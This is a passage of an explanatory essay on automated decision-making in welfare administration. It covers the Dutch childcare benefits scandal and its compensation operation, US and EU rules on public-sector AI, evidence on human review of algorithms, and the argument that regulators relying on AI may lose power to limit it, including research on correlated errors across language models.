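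But the delay before the pause was still more than two years, and someone with no other income can miss the rent after losing a benefit for even a few weeks. The 2022 law already contained the safeguard reformers usually ask for, a human decision before the harm, but it failed because nobody made sure the software applied it. The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and the employment department accepted the recommendations addressed to it (DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025)).

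## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and how it was corrected

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). It demanded that they repay childcare benefits, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. Unlike Robodebt, the scandal involved machine learning. A risk-scoring model that used nationality helped to choose whose claims officials checked. The model discriminated and is the best-known part of the scandal, but it did so much damage only because a strict reading of the law turned small faults into huge debts. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters, often without using the model.

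### How a €300 shortfall became a €10,000 debt

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the cost of registered childcare, depending on the parents' income. Parents estimated their costs for the coming year, and the tax authority paid the allowance in advance with few checks. Parents had to pay the rest themselves and be able to prove they had done so. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, says that until 2011 the authority's computers were so inadequate that it sometimes checked a claim five years after paying it.

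Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,500. The state pays 80% of this, €10,000, as an allowance, and the parent should pay the other €2,500 but pays only €2,200. Under what became known as the "all or nothing" approach, the tax authority set the allowance at zero and demanded the €10,000 back. Under a proportionate rule, it would recalculate the allowance as 80% of the €12,200 actually spent, or €9,760, and ask for €240 back.

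The authority could go back five years, so a parent who made the same mistake every year would owe €50,000. If officials thought a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and required the full sum in 24 equal instalments. For a debt of €50,000, that is €2,083 a month. Parents who couldn't pay risked having their cars seized and their homes sold.

Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In 94% of cases it was unjustified, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents the grounds. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), a review by Council of Europe constitutional experts, reports these figures from the inquiry.

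The harshness began with the law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected the advice, essentially because it wanted the benefits office to run like a machine and exceptions would slow it down. Parliament then passed the law without a general hardship clause.

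### Investigations of whole groups

Even before 2011, the tax authority responded to suspected fraud at a childcare organisation by stopping the allowances of all the parents there and checking them as a group. The approach became much more aggressive in 2013, after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. The gang had nothing to do with childcare, but politicians demanded tougher action on benefit fraud in general.

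That year the authority set up a team called CAF to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. The team assumed that 80% of the parents linked to a suspect organisation were bad and 20% were good. In its best-known case, CAF 11, it investigated a childminding agency, and the authority stopped payments to the parents who used it. The National Ombudsman later examined how this affected 232 families. Even by the team's own assumption, about 46 of those families would have been innocent. The CAF 11 investigation eventually found no fraud.

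The people who ran these operations had a financial reason to continue them. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing incorrect payments. Reclaiming €10,000 for a €300 fault would help to meet such a target much more than reclaiming €240.

Parents also struggled to find out what they had done wrong. They could complain only through a call centre, and the Venice Commission reports that staff apparently had internal instructions from 2013 not to help these parents.

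### What the risk model did

The tax authority's new computer system, introduced in 2011, let it check far more applications before paying. A model chose the ones that looked suspicious. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The inquiry's report doesn't give the weight of each indicator, so readers can't tell from it how much a foreign nationality raised a particular parent's score.

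An application with a high score went to an official for a manual check. The official could ask for more documents, and the parent might have to wait longer for payment. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no explanation of the score. The official therefore couldn't tell whether an application had been marked as high-risk because of an unusual number of childcare hours or a foreign nationality, and so couldn't disregard nationality when it was the reason.

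In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to two practices outside the model: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and using nationality when searching for organised fraud. Amnesty described the use of nationality as racial profiling and warned that a self-learning model could reinforce its own bias.

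This can happen, as with inspection records, because officials find mistakes only among the people they check. The examples also included any errors in the officials' decisions. Since the authority treated minor discrepancies as fraud, a model trained on its records would learn to find parents with untidy paperwork.

### How much harm came from the model?

A hypothetical example can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the law. An agency pays allowances of €10,000 each to 100,000 parents, 10,000 of whom are foreign nationals, and has time to check 1,000. One in five parents in every group has made the €300 mistake described above. The agency chooses whom to check either at random or with a model that selects foreign nationals at three times the rate of citizens.

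| Selection and rule | Parents who must repay | Total demanded | Demanded from foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, proportionate | 200 | €48,000 | €4,800 |
| Biased model, proportionate | 200 | €48,000 | €12,000 |
| Random, all or nothing | 200 | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Biased model, all or nothing | 200 | €2,000,000 | €500,000 |

Replacing the biased model with random selection would cut the demands on foreign nationals by 60% but leave the total unchanged. A proportionate rule would cut everyone's debts by almost 98%. The example assumes the model is no better than chance at finding mistakes. A more accurate model would do more damage under the all-or-nothing rule, because it would find more parents who had made trivial mistakes.

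In the real events too, law and practice probably caused most of the financial harm, while the model helped determine who suffered it. Mass benefit stops and demands for full repayment began before the 2011 system, and the CAF team got its leads from staff tips in several departments. Putting a percentage on this would require knowing how many of the harmed parents the model had selected. The parliamentary inquiry doesn't settle the question, because risk profiles were outside its remit.

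The discrimination is still serious even if it accounts for a smaller share of the money. An agency that checks people more often because of their nationality wrongs them even if it finds nothing and they lose only time.

### Why the highest court agreed with the tax authority

Many parents went to court, and some won at first. The tax authority appealed to the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, which upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

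It had some reason to think the law left it no choice. Article 26 of the benefits law said that a parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery", and Parliament had considered a general hardship clause but had not added one. Dutch courts also cannot strike down an act of Parliament for violating the constitution. Judges who thought the result unfair could tell themselves that changing it was Parliament's job.

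The tax authority also sought rulings that would set a precedent. Once it had them, lower courts had good reason to follow them, and the division would have had to explain why a parent in a new case deserved better treatment than parents in earlier ones. In each case, the judges saw one family's missing receipts but not the thousands of similar demands. The Venice Commission adds that the authority seems to have left its general instructions out of the files it gave the courts.

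None of this fully excuses the court. Article 26 required parents to repay whatever amount was due, but it didn't say that a shortfall of €300 made the whole €10,000 due. The inquiry found that the courts had been harsher than the law required and had dismissed general principles, such as proportionality, that are meant to protect people. The court changed its interpretation in 2019 without any change to the wording of Article 26, which stayed in force until the end of 2020.

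### From the Ombudsman to the cabinet's resignation

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated the 232 families in CAF 11 with disproportionate harshness. He recommended compensation, but the authority expected parents to apply for damages themselves. Menno Snel, who became the responsible state secretary (a junior minister) that October, at first saw the affair as an isolated case.

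Sandra Palmen, the tax authority's own chief legal adviser on benefits, also warned of serious problems in the system in a 2017 memo. Officials left the memo out of factsheets prepared for the state secretary in 2019. Parliament received a version with the most important passages redacted in October 2020, and the full text only that December.

The parents' lawyers kept pressing their case, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated. In Parliament, Pieter Omtzigt, from a governing party, and Renske Leijten, from the opposition, repeatedly questioned ministers and asked for documents. In March 2019, Snel began to doubt that CAF 11 was an isolated case, and by June he understood how serious the problem was.

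On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position in two judgments that applied the principle of proportionality. Three weeks later, a committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found that the tax authority had been institutionally biased in the CAF 11 case and proposed a compensation scheme for the parents involved. In March 2020, further reports by the committee and the government's audit service showed that the problems were much wider, and the cabinet agreed to compensate other parents too.

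*Unprecedented injustice* followed in December 2020 and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after it.

The remaining institutions took longer to respond. In November 2021 the judicial division of the Council of State published a review of its own rulings, and the division's president apologised for changing course too late. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December for its use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Because one part of the state was paying another, the fines mattered mainly as a public finding of wrongdoing. In February 2024 a second, broader parliamentary inquiry found that all three branches of the state had failed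 people accused of benefit fraud and warned that it could happen again.

The Venice Commission considers the Netherlands a well-functioning state with strong institutions, so a generally weak legal system doesn't explain the failure. Bouwmeester compares the Dutch scandal with similar ones abroad, including one in Michigan, where an automated system made 34,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud. In each, parliaments and courts failed to restrain an agency that was pursuing fraud.

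### Compensating 44,000 parents

Repairing the damage has become a large bureaucratic operation. Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge of it. Palmen's progress report to Parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), gives the number of applicants, awards and objections. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of the government's answers to the lower house, gives the costs.

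| Position at the end of 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award after assessment | About €40,400 |
| Objections received | 19,903 |
| Objections unresolved | 8,703 |
| Total spent | About €6.9 billion |
| Total budget | About €11.3 billion |

Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. The calculation includes 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost and €500 for every half-year that the problem lasted. For a parent who faced a single demand of €10,000 and waited ten years, these items come to €12,500, or €22,500 with the €10,000 refunded, so the minimum would still apply. About 60% of victims received only the minimum. Basic compensation had cost just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, a quarter of total spending. The rest includes debt relief, further damages and the cost of running the operation.

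Almost all the initial assessments are finished, but the recovery agency still has a backlog of objections. In the last four months of 2025 it closed 1,839 objections and received 1,788 new ones, so the backlog fell by only 51. It should fall faster now that the agency is making few new assessments. Courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 cases, almost four in five.

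Parents can also claim for further losses, such as damage to their health. By March 2026 about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had finished the process. They can apply through the finance ministry's website, where they can get an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may want to be heard, and some may distrust the ministry whose tax authority harmed them. The foundation was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675.

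In October Palmen told Parliament that slow progress on objections and further damages was threatening the target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026)). Two days later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was expected to miss that target. Palmen said another year would cost about €200 million.

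### The parents who may not have been victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, citing seven people closely involved in the operation and internal emails and memos (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If so, almost half of the awards were wrong, and the mistaken payments, at €30,000 or more each, cost at least €600 million.

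The dispute is about the letters the tax authority used to ask parents for information. The government treated it as bias if the authority had stopped or cut an allowance without asking first. When it designed the compensation policy in 2020, the government drew on the CAF investigations, where staff handled files by hand and kept no central record of letters. Officials assumed that records of letters sent automatically to other parents were incomplete too. If a parent said no letter had come and the agency couldn't find a copy, it believed the parent.

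A record of those letters did exist. NL Times reports that the government's audit service investigated it and had no doubt about its accuracy. NRC's sources say that successive state secretaries knew about the record and blocked its use because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to Parliament, gives a milder account. It acknowledges earlier internal warnings, including one about information on letters sent in a certain period, but dates the first concrete evidence of the full record to the summer of 2024.

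The figure of 20,000 is uncertain even if the record is accurate, because a parent could qualify on several grounds, such as an excessive demand or a false label of gross negligence. Once the agency found that a letter was missing, it did not look for other signs of bias, so some parents who did get a letter may have been victims for another reason. The ministry says only a full reassessment of each case could settle this, and it will not reopen past awards or generally ask for money back.

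A single mistake could cost almost €700,000. A Dutch court found that a family that received this amount was not a victim of the scandal "with today's knowledge", according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

### Why mass corrections go wrong

An agency that corrects tens of thousands of decisions needs a standard test, just as it did when it made them. The test will reject some real victims and accept some people who were not harmed. The Dutch operation appears to have made both errors. Its quick first check missed 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. The fuller assessment also accepted the parents whose awards NRC questions.

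A stricter test would have wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more. Parents would have found it almost impossible to prove that a letter never arrived, and the state had already ruined them by demanding paperwork. The authority that had mistreated them held the records that could have helped. Believing parents was therefore defensible in 2020. The failure to test the assumption about missing records after officials had questioned it is harder to defend.

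The need for speed makes the problem worse. People who have waited for years need money quickly, but a quick check relies on whatever information is easiest to find, while a careful check takes longer and can still be wrong. Parents' objections succeeded at least partly in 37% of formal decisions, often because the agency had miscalculated the compensation or left out a year. Another official has to handle each objection, and a late decision can lead to a court case that takes up more of the agency's time.

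Reopening all the awards would repeat this. The agency completed 11,739 assessments in 2025. At that pace, reassessing 43,753 parents would take almost four years, and many of them would object to the new result. The government could instead reassess 400 randomly chosen cases, which would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken awards to within about five percentage points. The ministry could promise the parents in the sample that they would keep their money, although some would still find another investigation distressing.

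### Safeguards since the scandal

The most useful safeguards are legal. The Council of State ruled in 2019 that repayments must be proportionate, and in 2020 Parliament passed a hardship scheme that lets officials depart from the rules when the result would be unfair. These changes address the rule that did the most financial damage, under which parents could lose a whole year's allowance over a small fault. They would also limit the harm from a bad risk score, because a parent wrongly selected for a check would no longer risk that loss.

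The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, where public bodies describe the systems they use, their purpose and the data behind them. It had also commissioned a human rights impact assessment, published in 2021, to help officials consider discrimination before they introduce a system. In 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms.

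A register entry that listed Dutch citizenship among the model's indicators might have led a journalist or lawyer to challenge it years earlier. But the register depends on agencies to describe their own systems fully, and an entry that listed only "personal characteristics" would not have revealed that the model used citizenship. The register also covers only algorithms, so it would not have included the CAF team's assumption that 80% of parents were bad, which was a rule of thumb that staff applied themselves.

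## Rules that bind public bodies' own use of AI

The Dutch register shows which algorithms a public body uses, but it doesn't require the body to test them or stop using bad ones. Broader rules in the United States and the European Union try to do both. A White House memo sets out how US federal agencies should manage their riskiest AI. The EU's AI Act will place legal duties on public authorities, mostly from December 2027, and EU data protection law already limits fully automated decisions.

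A hypothetical example shows what each rule requires. A benefits agency pays 200,000 people and can check 2,000 of them a year. It uses machine learning to rank recipients by their estimated chance of fraud. Officials investigate the top 2,000 and can suspend a payment while they wait for documents.

### The American memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. The White House (2025) presented it as a way to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. The memo replaced a Biden administration memo but kept much of its structure. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. According to FAS, a science policy organisation, the newer memo leaves more to each agency's discretion. It also dropped a duty to notify people when AI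 had contributed to a decision against them.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memo from the Executive Office of the President, defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Under the memo, certain uses are presumed to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services, so the presumption also covers the ranking tool.

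The ranking can be a "principal basis" for an agency action even though an official decides whether fraud took place, because the decision to investigate someone is also an agency action and the ranking largely determines it. The US tax authority applies the same reasoning to audits under its own policy.

Before using the tool, the agency must test it in realistic conditions. It must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. The agency must give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and it should collect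 feedback from the public.

Agencies can avoid these requirements in several ways. An official can document why a listed use isn't high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. A pilot is exempt if its scale and duration are limited, though the memo doesn't define either limit. The agency must publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions that a listed use isn't high-impact, but it doesn't have to publish test results or impact assessments.

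Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this has worked. A use that is missing from an agency's internal list may never be checked, as could have happened with the tax authority's unlisted tools for criminal investigators. In December 2025 OMB issued another memo, M-26-04, on the political neutrality and truthfulness of the language models that agencies buy. It added conditions to contracts but did not change the practices for high-impact AI.

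The main enforcer is the agency's own chief AI officer, who also has to promote AI there. The Office of Management and Budget can ask for evidence, but it answers to the same president as most of the agencies and wants them to adopt AI faster. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it is independent of the agencies, but it can only recommend changes. Inspectors general can also investigate, though President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

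The memo also has two large gaps. It binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the state of Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Its definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so it would not cover an American system like Robodebt.

### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The important entry for benefit agencies covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, or that help to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. According to *Recital 58*, these uses are high-risk because people who receive such benefits usually depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

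The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes a tool that flags benefit applications for a fraud check as high-risk even if a case handler then decides, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The American memo leaves this question partly open. The same reasoning should cover a tool that ranks people who already receive a benefit. The Commission's guidelines on the subject were still a draft in mid-2026. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of the year as the target for a final version.

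Some tools on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if they do only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided that the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. This relies on the handler to notice anything important that the summary left out. The ranking tool could not use this exemption because it is unavailable to systems that profile people, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

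Under the EU AI Act, systems intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A model that picks tax returns for an ordinary audit would generally not face the strictest duties, while the US tax authority's policy treats the same kind of model as high-impact. The EU distinction can look arbitrary. The Dutch tax authority's childcare model would probably be high-risk today because it dealt with a benefit, but a model the authority used to audit the same parents' tax returns probably would not be.

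The list also focuses mainly on harm to individuals. In the Commission's examples, a system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement is not high-risk. Most tools for choosing factories to inspect or supervising banks would also fall outside that category, even though their mistakes can hurt many people indirectly.

### Duties, dates and enforcers in Europe

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own ranking tool is both. As provider, it must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system and show that it is accurate enough. It must also design the tool so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Providers of benefit systems assess for themselves whether they meet these requirements. The Act requires outside assessors mainly for products such as medical devices and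 for some biometric systems.

As the deployer, the agency must assign oversight to competent staff, keep logs, register its use of the system in an EU database and tell recipients that it uses the system on them. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. A recipient who was checked and cleared might not be entitled to an explanation, even if the check took a long time.

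The agency must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the tool, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes. The assessment describes how the agency will use the tool, who may be affected, how it could harm them, how people will oversee the tool and what happens if something goes wrong. The agency sends the results to a national regulator called a market surveillance authority, but doesn't need its approval.

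Parliament and the EU's governments changed the timetable in July 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties for benefit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. An agency that introduced the ranking tool in December 2026 could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before it had to comply fully.

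The amendments also make it easier to test a model for discrimination. An agency can't tell whether its model discriminates by ethnic origin without data on ethnic origin, which European law generally bars it from using. Deployers may now use such data to find and correct bias if nothing else would work and they follow strict safeguards, but the amendments don't require them to check for bias.

Market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order an agency to correct or withdraw a system. The Act requires these authorities to act independently, but each country chooses its own, and some countries were late in setting one up. Each country also decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can get the documentation, but under the 2026 changes they request it from the market surveillance authority.

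### The right concerning automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorise exceptions if it includes safeguards. Unlike the AI rules, Article 22 covers automated processing regardless of the technique used, so it can apply to a simple formula like the one behind Robodebt.

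An agency might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official approve each result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 22 would almost certainly apply if the ranking tool suspended payments automatically. It probably would not apply to a final decision that an official genuinely makes after investigating. It is harder to say whether it covers the choice of whom to investigate, where officials follow the ranking almost completely. Courts would have to decide whether an investigation affects a person seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

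Data protection authorities enforce this right, and EU law requires them to be completely independent of the bodies they supervise. They can impose fines and prohibit the use of personal data. They can be slow, though. The Dutch authority's findings about the childcare model came almost two years after the model stopped using nationality.

### The same tool under both regimes

The table assumes that the agency built the tool itself and that the EU's high-risk duties already apply.

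| Question | US federal agency | EU authority |
|---|---|---|
| What must it test? | Performance in realistic conditions and likely effects on rights | Accuracy, data quality, bias and effects on fundamental rights |
| Who reviews the tests? | Someone else in the agency | The agency itself, though a regulator can ask for the documents |
| What does the public see? | An entry in the AI inventory and summaries of waivers | An entry in the EU database |
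| What do recipients learn? | The memo requires no individual notice | That the agency uses the tool, plus an explanation of some decisions |
| What can they contest? | A harmful decision, "when appropriate" | A harmful decision, under national law, and they can complain to regulators |
| Who can stop the tool? | The agency, the White House or a court applying other laws | The agency, two kinds of regulator or a court |

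The American rules already apply to this tool. The EU rules give outsiders more power, but most of them don't apply to it yet. Courts in either system can act without waiting for AI rules. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to find people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and objected that outsiders could not check how the system worked.

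### Can people do the checking?

Both regimes depend heavily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such review and argued that people often cannot do what the policies ask. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Green also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who approves its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

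An official who investigates a recipient selected by the ranking tool, for example, can find out whether that person committed fraud, but can't tell from the file whether the model was right to put the person in the top 2,000. And someone has to compare thousands of cases to see that the model selects foreign nationals three times as often as citizens.

Experimental evidence is more mixed than Green's argument might suggest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands that compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, including the third, which involved 1,345 civil servants. In the second, a separate group of 904 people were more likely to follow advice that matched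 stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare scandal, which the researchers think had made them more alert to discrimination, an effect that may not last.

People can also fail to correct a biased AI system even when they trust it no more than they would a colleague. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. The participants worked in banking and human resources, but their task resembled that of a benefits official choosing between applicants.

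The best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which for a time made some of the risk scores used by child welfare staff wrong. Staff used the scores to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had other information about the family, which probably helped.

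A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. Human review can therefore be better than no review and still miss many of the machine's mistakes. The experiment with Greek teachers also showed that having the right information isn't always enough.

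### Making human review work

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives could then reject the tool. Neither the American memo nor the AI Act goes this far. Both require competent or trained reviewers, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The 2026 amendments also softened the AI Act's general duty on staff training, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI.

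An agency could test for itself whether a ranking influences its reviewers. In a *blind second review*, another official examines the same file without seeing the ranking or the first decision. Suppose the first officials found fraud in 60 of 200 flagged recipients' files, but the second group finds it in only 36. Ordinary disagreement would usually go in both directions, so a gap this large suggests that the ranking is influencing the first officials. The agency should mix in some files chosen at random, or the second group will guess that every file came from the top of the list. The US tax authority already uses a simpler version, hiding a model's scores from some of the employees who review corporate returns.

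*Random audits* test the ranking rather than the reviewers. Like random audits of tax returns, they would show what the model misses and whether it selects some groups unfairly. Suppose the agency made 200 of its 2,000 checks random. If officials find fraud in 30% of flagged cases and 2% of random ones, those 200 checks would uncover about 4 cases of fraud instead of 60. The actual loss would be smaller than 56 cases, because the random checks would replace those on the lowest-ranked cases, where fraud is less common. Random checks should be as light as possible, because they would include people who have done nothing suspicious.

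The agency could also require a minimum review time for each case. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes to review a proposal to repeal a regulation. At that rate, 2,000 cases take 400 hours, or about a quarter of one official's working year. At two hours each, they take 4,000 hours and need two and a half officials. An agency paying 200,000 people can afford that, but a manager under pressure to save money will find the extra time easy to cut. A minimum time also can't ensure that officials review cases carefully, so it works best together with blind reviews.

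### The missing tests for AI agents

If people miss many of an AI system's mistakes, an agency needs to find more of them before it starts using the system. It can test a ranking model on past cases with known outcomes. Testing an AI agent that requests documents, summarises replies and assembles a case is harder, because an error at any step can affect the result.

Developers usually measure agents with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked whether any benchmark measures what a public body needs to know. They used research on public administration to set criteria for a useful benchmark. It should test whole processes made up of connected tasks, use realistic material, and cover work that public bodies do or that has to meet similar legal standards. It should also report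 what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

They then used a language model, checked against expert judgements, to assess 1,304 papers about agent benchmarks. None met all the criteria. The largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in measures beyond simple performance.

Testing the whole process matters because studies of the Dutch and Michigan scandals, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, often blame them on too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. An AI agent might be right about eligibility in 98% of test cases but fail to notice that a letter went to an old address, and the recipient would then lose the benefit for not replying.

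Agencies can still run useful tests despite this finding. The study's criteria describe an ideal, without regard to whether anyone could afford to build a benchmark that met them all. An agency could combine several existing benchmarks, or make its own test from closed cases, including some where an appeal showed that officials had been wrong. Neither option requires access to the inside of a vendor's model. The American memo already directs agencies without that access to query the system and examine the answers.

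## Does using AI weaken a regulator's power to limit it?

The American and European rules both assume that a public body can use AI and still police it. The theory of "gradual disempowerment", which Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that people could lose control of their societies step by step without any AI system seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with older accounts in which AI takes over suddenly.

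The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments need people. A state that depends on taxpayers and officials has to keep most of them reasonably content. If machines come to do the same work better or more cheaply, the state will need people less and have less reason to serve them. A society that noticed this would turn to its regulators and courts to set limits, but they are under the same pressure to adopt AI and might by then depend on the systems they were supposed to limit.

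For regulators, the worry comes down to five claims:

- Regulators depend on the same AI suppliers as the firms they regulate.
- The model that reviews a submission makes the same errors as the model that wrote it.
- Staff who rely on AI lose the skill to judge without it.
- A regulator can't easily forbid what it does itself.
- Once AI has absorbed the workload, the regulator can't go back.

Researchers have tested the claim about shared errors in many experiments. The other four rest mostly on reasoning and a few cases.

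### Sharing a supplier

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, warns that AI companies could use their position as government suppliers to gain special advantages and evade oversight, especially if agencies lack the staff to compare products. This matters most to agencies that regulate AI companies, and less to, for example, a drug regulator that uses Google's model but seldom has to rule on Google.

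Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, expect Britain to name major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation. Financial supervisors could then be overseeing the companies whose models they use in their supervisory work.

A regulator that buys the same AI product as a bank, on the same terms, can also end up knowing no more than the bank about what could go wrong. Reed and colleagues point out that customers may never hear of weaknesses the model's developer knows about, and that the developer doesn't know how customers will use the model.

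The FDA's forced move from Claude to Gemini is mixed evidence. It shows that a regulator can lose its main model within days. But the White House, not Anthropic, cut off access, and the FDA found a replacement within months.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a company writes its application with one model and the regulator reviews it with another, the reviewing model should catch many of the writing model's errors if the two models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was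 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The pattern also appears in legal questions, which are closer to a regulator's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

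Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. (Zero would mean that one model's errors say nothing about another's.) A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

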